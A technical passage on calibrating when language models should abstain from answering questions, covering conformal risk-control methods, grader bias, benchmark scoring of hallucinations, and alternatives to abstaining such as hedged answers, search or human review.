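Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets the limit. The error rate among released answers doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, so the search can move in the wrong direction. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method returns a bound along with the threshold, and they acknowledge that the bound can be far from the target if the score ranks answers badly. An operator should therefore check that the bound is within the limit.

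#### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to language models. The method accepts a threshold only if it and every stricter one pass. This amounts to fixed-sequence testing, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. Applied literally, the rule would often fail at the start, because the upper bound on the error rate after a single correct answer is 95%. Semantic entropy, the default score for free-form answers, can avoid this because many answers may tie at an entropy of zero.

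COIN kept the average error rate below the limit in tests of five models on trivia and multiple-choice questions. These tests used half the data for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% limit on the multiple-choice questions, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method called conformal alignment. COIN was more cautious when only a tenth of the data was used for calibration. On trivia with the same 15% limit, its average test error rate was then 10.2%, compared with 12.6% with half the data.

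With Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, the version with Hoeffding's looser bound kept 92% of correct multiple-choice answers and the Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%, even though a looser bound can't release more answers from the same calibration set. The difference arises because Wang and colleagues scored a split as zero whenever its test error exceeded the limit. The Clopper–Pearson version must have exceeded it in at least 13 of the 100 splits. These excesses don't refute the guarantee, which concerns the true error rate. When the calibration and test halves are the same size, chance alone can push the measured test error over the limit in about 12% of splits.

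#### The confidence-interval method of Dong and Shinnou

Dong and Shinnou published a similar method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (July 2026). They tested seven models, using semantic entropy over ten samples. The table gives averages for five of the models on trivia questions with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The averages leave out failed splits, where no threshold passed.

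| Model | Error rate without abstention | 5% limit: error rate | Coverage | Failed splits | 10% limit: error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 of 100 | 8.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 of 100 | 9.0% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 of 100 | 9.1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 of 100 | 8.6% | 52% |
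| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 of 100 | 8.6% | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B made more errors overall than Qwen2.5-14B but could answer more questions under the 5% limit, because fewer of its highest-scoring answers were wrong. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% limit, six of the seven models failed in all 100 splits.

The theorem behind the method doesn't cover these experiments. It requires a grid of thresholds fixed in advance and divides δ by the number of thresholds. The printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, uses the full δ each time, and keeps the last threshold that passes, even if earlier ones failed. Dong and Shinnou justify the full δ by citing fixed-sequence testing, but they omit its rule of stopping at the first failure. The true chance of breaking the limit may therefore be higher than δ. A developer who wants the guarantee can add the stopping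 rule or use the theorem's corrected δ.

Vicuna-7B's 5.7% error rate at the 5% limit comes from the single split that passed. A guarantee at 95% confidence allows a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit in up to 5% of calibration sets. If very few sets yield a threshold, most of those may have passed by luck. On the multiple-choice questions, Vicuna-13B passed in 14 splits, and its average error rate was 5.5%, also above the limit. A developer who keeps trying new scores or new samples until one passes runs the same risk, and should divide δ by the number of attempts.

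### Errors per question and errors per answer

Some methods limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. If that share is 5% and the system answers 10% of questions, half of its answers are wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) calls the share of all questions "marginal deployment risk" and the error rate among released answers "selective deployment risk". Papers often use "error rate" or "hallucination rate" for either one, so a buyer should ask what the denominator is.

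The method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, conformal abstention, limits the share of all questions. If a threshold releases *k* wrong answers on *n* calibration questions, it meets the limit α when

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next question as if the system had answered it wrongly. With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the developer takes the lowest threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers.

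This works without a correction for multiple tests because raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released. The error rate among answers is harder to control because raising the threshold also reduces the total number of answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods avoid this difficulty by limiting the expected loss over all questions.

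The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that exceeds the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe other versions that use confidence bounds to stay within the limit with high probability.

They tested the methods with Gemini Pro on trivia and on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The score was the model's estimate of how many of ten extra samples agreed with its main answer. On the puzzles, with 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly, the system answered 8.2% of questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%, so 9.3% of the answers it gave were wrong. When the score was the answer's log-probability, it answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 21.9%, so 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Both versions met the limit, but the second would have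 exceeded a 10% limit on selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong.

With 300 calibration questions, one of the high-probability versions gave wrong answers to an average of 11% to 11.5% of questions, depending on the score. Its guarantee was to stay within 10% in 95% of cases. Each average covers only ten samples, but the result is a good reason to test any implementation on graded questions that it hasn't used.

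Measuring wrong answers as a share of all questions is sensible for an operator who has to deal with the total number of errors, such as a support team that must correct every wrong reply. A user who has just received an answer needs to know the share of given answers that are wrong.

### What breaks the guarantee

#### Changed questions

The guarantees require the calibration and live questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so any live question could just as well have been in the calibration set. As with corrected scores, the error rate can exceed the limit if the live questions become harder, even if the calibration set is enlarged with more of the old questions.

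Even if the questions don't change, the limit applies only to the average over all of them. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a small group can exceed the limit without anyone noticing. Certifying a 5% limit separately for each of ten groups, with δ divided among them, requires at least 104 released answers per group, even if all of them are correct.

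#### A changed model

Dong and Shinnou assume that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed. A new model version, prompt or sampling temperature therefore voids the guarantee. Even a more accurate model voids it, because the model's remaining errors may have higher scores than before. The developer then has to grade new answers and repeat the search.

Providers sometimes change a model without notice, which is another reason to keep grading live answers. If these grades suggest that the error rate has passed the limit, the operator should raise the threshold or stop the model from answering until a new calibration is complete.

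#### A biased grader

The guarantee covers the error rate as measured by the grader. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a certified error rate of 5% allows a true error rate of up to 7.1%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, the measured error rate can't fall much below 10%, so no threshold will meet a 5% limit, however good the system is.

The trivia experiments show how much this can matter. Wang and colleagues counted a free-form answer as correct if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.7, while Dong and Shinnou used 0.6. Under a 23% limit, 19% of the answers that COIN released from Qwen2.5-14B were wrong. Dong and Shinnou counted 8.8% of the same model's trivia answers as wrong, with no abstention. The more lenient cut-off probably explains part of the gap, though the papers may differ in other ways, such as answer generation.

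A developer can lower the limit on the measured error rate to allow for the grader's mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do this by noting that the true number of errors is at most the number the grader reports plus the number it misses. They checked 100 pairs of answers and references by hand for each set of questions. On the puzzles, their chosen grader made four mistakes, so they allow for a true error rate up to (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about five percentage points, above the measured one. To keep the true rate within 10%, the developer would then have to certify a measured rate of 5%. On trivia, the grader made no mistakes in the sample, and the allowance was one point. These allowances apply to errors as a share of all questions. For a limit on selective risk, the developer should check the grader on answers above the threshold, since a few missed errors change the rate more when the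 system gives fewer answers.

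## What a fixed high threshold costs

A threshold high enough to remove most wrong answers also removes correct ones, and how many depends largely on the confidence score. Terven and colleagues applied the same thresholds to two scores for the same answers. At a threshold of 0.85, a system would answer two of 2,000 trivia questions using one score and about 420 using the other.

### Two scores at the same threshold

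Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers without documents to consult and with extended reasoning switched off. The first score, which Terven and colleagues call the filter, was the model's own P(True), corrected with a logistic curve fitted to 500 graded answers. The second, which they call the selector, came from a trained judge. To build it, they had the model answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, graded the 8,000 answers by exact match, and trained a small set of added weights to predict whether each answer was correct. They trained the selector three times with different random seeds and corrected its scores using the same 500 answers.

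The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open. The selector's figures are averages over the three training runs.

| Questions | Threshold | Filter: coverage | Selective risk | Selector: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
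| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At 0.65, both systems answered about the same share of the trivia questions, so the selector's lower selective risk shows that it was better at picking out correct answers. At 0.85, the selector gave about 418 answers, 371 correct and 47 wrong.

Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 training labels to fit a logistic curve to the original P(True) score, and the results hardly changed, so having more graded answers doesn't alone explain the selector's advantage. Unlike a logistic curve, the selector could learn which kinds of answers the model tends to get wrong.

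Given the filter's confidence score, withholding nearly every answer was correct. A threshold of 0.85 implies that a wrong answer loses 5.7 times what a correct one gains. Under that scoring, the 804 answers the filter gave at 0.65 would have lost about 430 points, while the two it gave at 0.85 gained 2. The selector gained about 104 points at 0.85. An operator who lowered the filter's threshold to get more answers would have accepted a loss that the selector's better confidence score avoids.

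Terven and colleagues also ran both systems at six thresholds on a smaller set of 200 trivia questions.

| Threshold | Filter: coverage | Selective risk | Selector: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 46.5% | 22.6% | 45.7% | 16.1% |
| 0.65 | 41.0% | 23.2% | 42.3% | 14.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.5% | 17.0% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 0% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 0% | undefined | 10.3% | 1.6% |
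| 0.95 | 0% | undefined | 1.3% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the filter's answers were 83% correct. P(True) could not identify a sizeable group of more reliable answers, so almost no calibrated scores exceeded 0.85. The selector lost coverage more gradually, but at 0.95 it answered only about one question in 75.

#### Real search queries

On NQ-Open, the high threshold had a different problem, which was that too many of the answers that passed it were wrong. If the scores were calibrated, fewer than 15% of the answers above 0.85 would be wrong. Across its three runs, the selector gave about 65 answers at that threshold, and about 22 of them, or about a third, were wrong. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, the selector did worse than a system that never answers. The filter gave one answer, which was wrong.

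The selector still ranked the search-query answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But both corrections came from trivia questions, and the corrected scores were too high for search queries. Recalibrating on search queries would have lowered the scores, probably leaving very few answers above 0.85. Raising the threshold didn't help either. On 200 search queries, the selector's selective risk was 35% at 0.75 and 38% at 0.90, although the second figure is based on only about 13 answers.

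#### Training the model to abstain

Terven and colleagues also had the model decide whether to answer. When they put the threshold in the prompt and told the model to reply "IDK" if its confidence was lower, it answered 79% of the trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. They then trained it with four versions of reinforcement learning, running each three times. Average coverage ranged from 27.5% to 46.3% and selective risk from 22% to 31%. The selector's risk was lower, at 14.5% with 30.9% coverage. The differences between versions changed from run to run, so the experiment doesn't show which training method is best.

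In the two versions trained on several thresholds per question, raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points. The training method may be part of the reason, because it compared each reply's reward with the average for other replies to the same question. If none of the replies declined to answer, a higher threshold lowered every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancelled the change. The twelve runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, while training the three selectors took 1.9 hours.

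#### The grading audit

These results depend on exact match, which often rejects correct answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies, half from each question set. ChatGPT proposed the labels and one person checked them all, without seeing the automatic grades or which method had produced each reply. Of the 62 replies that exact match had marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 correct and 19 wrong, and could not decide on three.

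The sample deliberately covered particular combinations of grades and decisions, so this doesn't mean that exact match is wrong two times out of three when it rejects an answer. Correcting the labels barely changed the selector's advantage over the filter on trivia. On search queries, the selector's average score rose from −0.012 to −0.004 points per question (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006), so it may or may not be better than never answering.

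The audit has several weaknesses. A reviewer who sees a proposed label may tend to accept it, and the reviewer could also see the reference answers. No second person labelled the replies independently. Replies outside the audit kept their exact-match grades.

The audit also left the scores unchanged, although they were calibrated on labels from exact-match grading. When exact match marks correct answers wrong, it lowers the calibrated scores, so the filter may be withholding some answers because of grading errors. A developer should fix the grader before concluding that a threshold is too strict.

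### GopherCite

DeepMind used a learned score to withhold free-form answers in 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters that answered questions with a quotation from a web page. It worked in four steps:

1. The system sent the question to Google Search and collected the top results.
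2. The model wrote several candidate answers, each based on one page and supported by an exact quotation from it.
3. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scored every candidate.
4. The system showed the highest-scoring candidate, or declined to answer if the score was too low.

Raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to support it. On a subset of Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, 80% of answers were good when the system answered everything. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, 90% of the remaining answers were good. On requests for explanations posted on the ELI5 forum, the share of good answers rose from 67% to 80%.

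These percentages imply that the system withheld roughly 20 good answers and 13 bad ones for every 100 search queries, and about 14 good answers and 20 bad ones for every 100 ELI5 questions. If abstaining itself does neither good nor harm, withholding these answers is worthwhile on the search queries when a bad answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. On ELI5, it is worthwhile when a bad answer does at least 0.7 times as much. The same abstention rate was therefore easier to justify on the harder ELI5 questions, where more of the low-scoring answers were bad.

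GopherCite's operators could choose what share of questions to decline. Setting that share makes coverage predictable but lets the error rate vary with the questions, whereas a fixed threshold lets coverage vary. The ratings also measured whether answers were supported, not whether they were true. Menick and colleagues found on TruthfulQA that the system could support false claims with real quotations.

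### What public scores reward

Many leaderboards rank models by accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini by this measure, although it gave 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions and two more correct ones.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to penalize wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the model answers without search tools. A grading model marks each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with these four grades, the two main measures are

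Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score has an error penalty of 1, so a model that abstains on everything scores 0. A score of 0 would have placed fourth among 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5.

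#### Claude Fable 5.1 on the current version

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 22% of the model's replies were wrong. The other 10% were partly correct or not attempted.

Selective risk divides the wrong answers by all answers given, which is 22/(68 + 22), or about 24%, leaving partly correct replies aside. The hallucination rate divides the same wrong answers by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which is 22/(100 − 68), or about 69%. An answer from Claude Fable 5.1 on questions like these therefore has about a 24% chance of being wrong, not 69%. The higher figure means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

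In the first version of the benchmark, two models with very different hallucination rates had similar selective risk. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues place it among models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability". GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. By the same calculation, selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was about 58% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 56% for GPT-5.

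A model's hallucination rate can also fall even if the model can't recognise its errors. If an operator withheld half of Claude Fable 5.1's replies at random, the model would give 34% correct and 11% wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would fall from 69% to 17%. Selective risk would stay at 24%, and the net score would halve to 23.

#### The models that abstain most

In the current table, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the highest net score, 54. Based on its hallucination rate and net score, about 59% of its replies were correct, 4.6% were wrong, and 37% were partly correct or not attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and 17 fewer wrong ones.

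The table below shows scores for these two models and the two from OpenAI's comparison under an error penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. Scores are in points per 100 questions, and selective risk excludes partly correct replies.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk | Hallucination rate | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
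| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 4.6% | 7% | 11% | 54 | 18 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% | −51 | −651 |
| Any model that always abstains | Either | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how these replies would score for an operator with strict requirements. Three of the four models would score lower than if they had declined every question. The column doesn't show how well the models could follow a strict rule, because the AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't state a penalty. Under the benchmark's own scoring, any answer with more than a 50% chance of being correct raises the expected score. A model told that the penalty was 9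 might abstain more often, and an operator could also withhold its low-confidence answers. The models would have to be compared at equal coverage to show which has the better confidence score.

The published figures give only an upper limit on Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy. It isn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left at least half unanswered or only partly answered. Its low hallucination rate came with a large loss of coverage, though its answers were probably much more reliable than those of Claude Fable 5.1.

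A model with very little knowledge can also have a very low hallucination rate. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model that does not reason before answering, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It probably declined nearly every question. OpenAI notes that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

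The weights used to combine these measures matter too. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives up to 10 points out of 100 for accuracy on the benchmark and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that always abstains would get all of those 5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 10.3 of the 15 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, half as many as the first, and leaves out those that most models had learned to answer, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

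A buyer should ask what percentage of questions the model answered correctly, partly correctly, wrongly and not at all. With those four numbers, the buyer can compute selective risk and coverage and apply an error penalty that suits their use.

### How people respond to uncertainty

Whether withholding an answer helps depends partly on what the user would have done with it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to its actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right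 answers from wrong ones.

This supports telling users about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they like it or keep using a system that expresses it. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. He added that estimating uncertainty requires extra computation. He accepted that this could be worth the cost where errors are expensive, but thought companies had little incentive to pay for it in consumer products.

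His argument is somewhat persuasive because users notice an abstention at once but may never notice a wrong answer. A company that measures satisfaction right after each reply may therefore find that guessing looks better than abstaining, even if guessing harms users later.

However, the 30% figure is an assumption about everyday use, and the abstention rate depends heavily on the questions. The 52% rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini comes from SimpleQA, whose questions are hard by design. People who ask a chatbot to edit a letter or explain a common word would rarely see an abstention. The rate also depends on the confidence score, as the difference between the filter and the selector from Terven and colleagues shows.

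What users would get instead of an abstention also matters. Users who left gpt-5-thinking-mini for o4-mini would gain very few correct answers on questions like SimpleQA's. They might leave anyway if they couldn't tell the difference, so an operator should measure whether they do by using different thresholds for randomly chosen groups of users. Useful measures include how often people return, act on a wrong answer, or look elsewhere after an abstention.

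OpenAI proposes changing the main benchmarks to penalize confident errors. That would give developers a reason to train models that abstain, but it wouldn't by itself change what users prefer.

### Alternatives to silence

A system with a low-confidence answer can do more than reply "I don't know".

#### A hedged answer

The system can give the answer and say that it is uncertain, which provides information that users would lose if it declined. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people can use this information if the wording matches the real chance of error. If every answer carries the same hedge, people can't use it to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. Hedging also works better for a person choosing a film, who can accept a guess, than for a program that copies the answer into a database and may ignore the warning.

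Benchmarks often treat hedged guesses as abstentions. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a famous thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, and the reply is graded "not attempted". A reply that hedged between two wrong names would get the same grade. A developer who shows hedged guesses to users should grade them separately and report how often they are right.

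#### A less specific answer

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a launch date. Four say 1 October 1998, five give other dates in 1998, and one says 1999. Only 40% of the samples support the full date, but 90% support the year 1998. After calibration, the score for the year might pass a threshold that the score for the full date fails. The system could then answer "1998", which may be all the user needs.

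The less specific answer still has to be useful. "In the twentieth century" would have even more support but would rarely help anyone. Benchmarks give little credit for less specific answers. For example, if the exact heating value of a fuel is 24.8, AA-Omniscience marks "25" partly correct, which adds nothing to the net score. An operator can set a more generous rule for questions where an approximate answer is useful.

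#### A search

Searching helps when the answer exists but the model can't produce it on its own. The system can search only when the confidence score is low, rather than on every question. It then needs a new score for the new answer, because the search may find nothing relevant or return a misleading page.

Being able to search also changes the threshold for answering from memory. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, each search deducts 0.2, and answers found by search are right 97% of the time. Searching then earns 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 − 0.2, or 0.5 points on average. Answering from memory earns more only if the answer has over a 95% chance of being correct. Without the search, the threshold would be 90%. A reliable alternative with a small penalty therefore justifies a stricter threshold, because the user can still get an answer when the model withholds its first one.

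#### A human

People can resolve questions that neither the model nor a search can answer, but only a limited number. If a company receives 1,000 questions a day and its staff can answer 200, the system must handle at least 800. At a threshold of 0.85, Terven and colleagues' selector would have sent 79% of the trivia questions to staff, and the filter would have sent nearly all of them. The company would need a better score, a better model or more staff. It could also lower the threshold until staff could handle the remaining questions, but the system would then release more errors.

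Human reviewers take longer to answer than the model and can be wrong too. The system should therefore tell the user how long the reply will take, and send the reviewer the question with any documents it has found. Showing the reviewer the model's rejected answer may save time, but it may also lead the reviewer to repeat the model's mistake.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold for every question is easy to explain and audit. The operator has one rule to document and one set of released answers to check against the error limit. Staff can't quietly lower the standard for a difficult customer or a busy day. A fixed threshold also makes it easier to notice changes in the questions or the model. If coverage drops from 60% to 40%, one or the other has probably changed.

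Wrong answers do more harm in some uses than in others, so a single threshold doesn't suit them all. The results for Terven and colleagues' selector on 200 trivia questions give a rough estimate of the points lost by using one. The table shows points per 100 questions for two uses, one where an error loses 1.5 points (matching threshold 0.60) and another where it loses 9 (matching threshold 0.90).

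| Threshold | Error loses 1.5 points | Error loses 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 27 | −28 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 |

If the operator uses a threshold of 0.90 for both uses, the low-stakes use loses 17 of its 27 points, and its coverage falls from 46% to 10%. If the operator uses 0.60 for both, the high-stakes use scores lower than it would if the model declined every question. A single threshold would therefore have to be the higher one, and users of the low-stakes service would get far fewer answers.

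Setting different thresholds for different uses requires a reliable way to tell the uses apart. If the system sets one threshold per conversation, a medical question asked during a conversation about a film could get the lower one. Users might also learn to describe a question as casual to get an answer. Each threshold needs its own error-rate check, which multiplies the grading work, and an auditor has to know which threshold applied to each answer.

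Two or three fixed thresholds are a sensible compromise for most operators. The operator can assign each threshold to a product or task, such as film recommendations, customer accounts or drug doses, and use the strictest one when the category is unclear. The system should record the score, threshold and calibration version for every question, including those it declines. An auditor can then reproduce each decision, and once someone has graded a sample of the withheld answers, the operator can estimate how many correct answers were lost at each threshold.

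## Having the model apply the threshold itself

In the systems described so far, the model always writes an answer and a separate filter decides whether the user sees it. A developer can instead leave that decision to the model, either by using the prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer or by training the model to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. This needs no separate confidence score, but the developer no longer has a threshold to adjust at any time and has to test whether the model abstains as often as the stakes require.

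A vague instruction may have little effect. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of OpenAI's own researchers and told the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such guesses to two causes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature article that develops the argument of OpenAI's 2025 paper.

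The first cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The text includes people's birthdays, so a model that imitates it well will also state birthdays, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times. The proof covers models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach them to abstain.

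The second cause is that developers usually compare models by accuracy, and a guess with any chance of being right raises accuracy on average. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Making a model abstain more often therefore usually lowers its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, guessing may score higher than admitting uncertainty, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

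### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the rule out of the question, so the model can't adjust to it. The rule can penalize errors, for example by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. It can instead give partial credit for abstaining, for example 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from the second set of scores and dividing by 0.25 gives the first set, so both imply a threshold of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues used partial credit because it is easier to understand, and a small test suggested that penalties work about as well.

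An open rubric can also instruct a model to guess. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs Haas and colleagues' benchmark with a prompt describing it as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tried the same idea on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
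| GPT-5-mini | Told that errors have no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told that errors have no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the question alone, o4-mini had the higher accuracy. Once both models knew that guessing was free, GPT-5-mini did.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have been abstaining on questions it was less likely to answer correctly. The instruction to guess added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The 9% figure assumes that the instruction didn't change the answers GPT-5-mini was already giving.

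### Four models at four thresholds

Kalai and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions. They asked each question alone, then with a rubric at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

They also tried a consistency check as a simple outside filter. The model answers the question twice, and another call to the same model judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

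The published scores at penalties 0 and 1 are enough to work out how many answers were correct and how many were wrong. These are the results per 100 questions when the prompt contained no rubric.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk | With check: correct | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 28% | 61 | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 47% | 42 | 14 | 25% |
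| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 49% | 36 | 15 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 45% | 34 | 20 | 37% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong and 10 correct answers per 100 questions. Many operators would accept that tradeoff, but on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, its score would drop by ten points. Kalai and colleagues see this as a reason developers don't adopt such checks.

The next table shows points per 100 questions at an error penalty of 1, with and without the rubric in the prompt.

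| Model | Question only | Rubric only | Check only | Rubric and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rubric helped every model. The check alone did about as well as the rubric for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and clearly better for the other two, even though the prompt didn't state the penalty. The check needs two answers and a judgment for every question, while the rubric adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. Using both gave the best score for all four models.

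#### Higher penalties

Kalai and colleagues found that in every case but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they didn't abstain enough: at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

With an error penalty of *L*, a score is negative only when the selective risk exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). The negative scores therefore mean that more than 25% of the answers were wrong when the prompt set a threshold of 0.75, and more than 10% were wrong at 0.9. Both error rates would have been lower if the models had answered only when their chance of being right was above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, but the scores alone can't rule out that the models had reasonable estimates of their own accuracy and failed to act on them.

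The check improved the scores at these penalties too, but it is a weak filter for strict requirements. With no rubric in the prompt, only Gemini 3 Pro had a selective risk well below 25% after the check, and none of the four models got below 10%. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the operator can't make the check stricter without generating more answers.

#### Limits of the experiment

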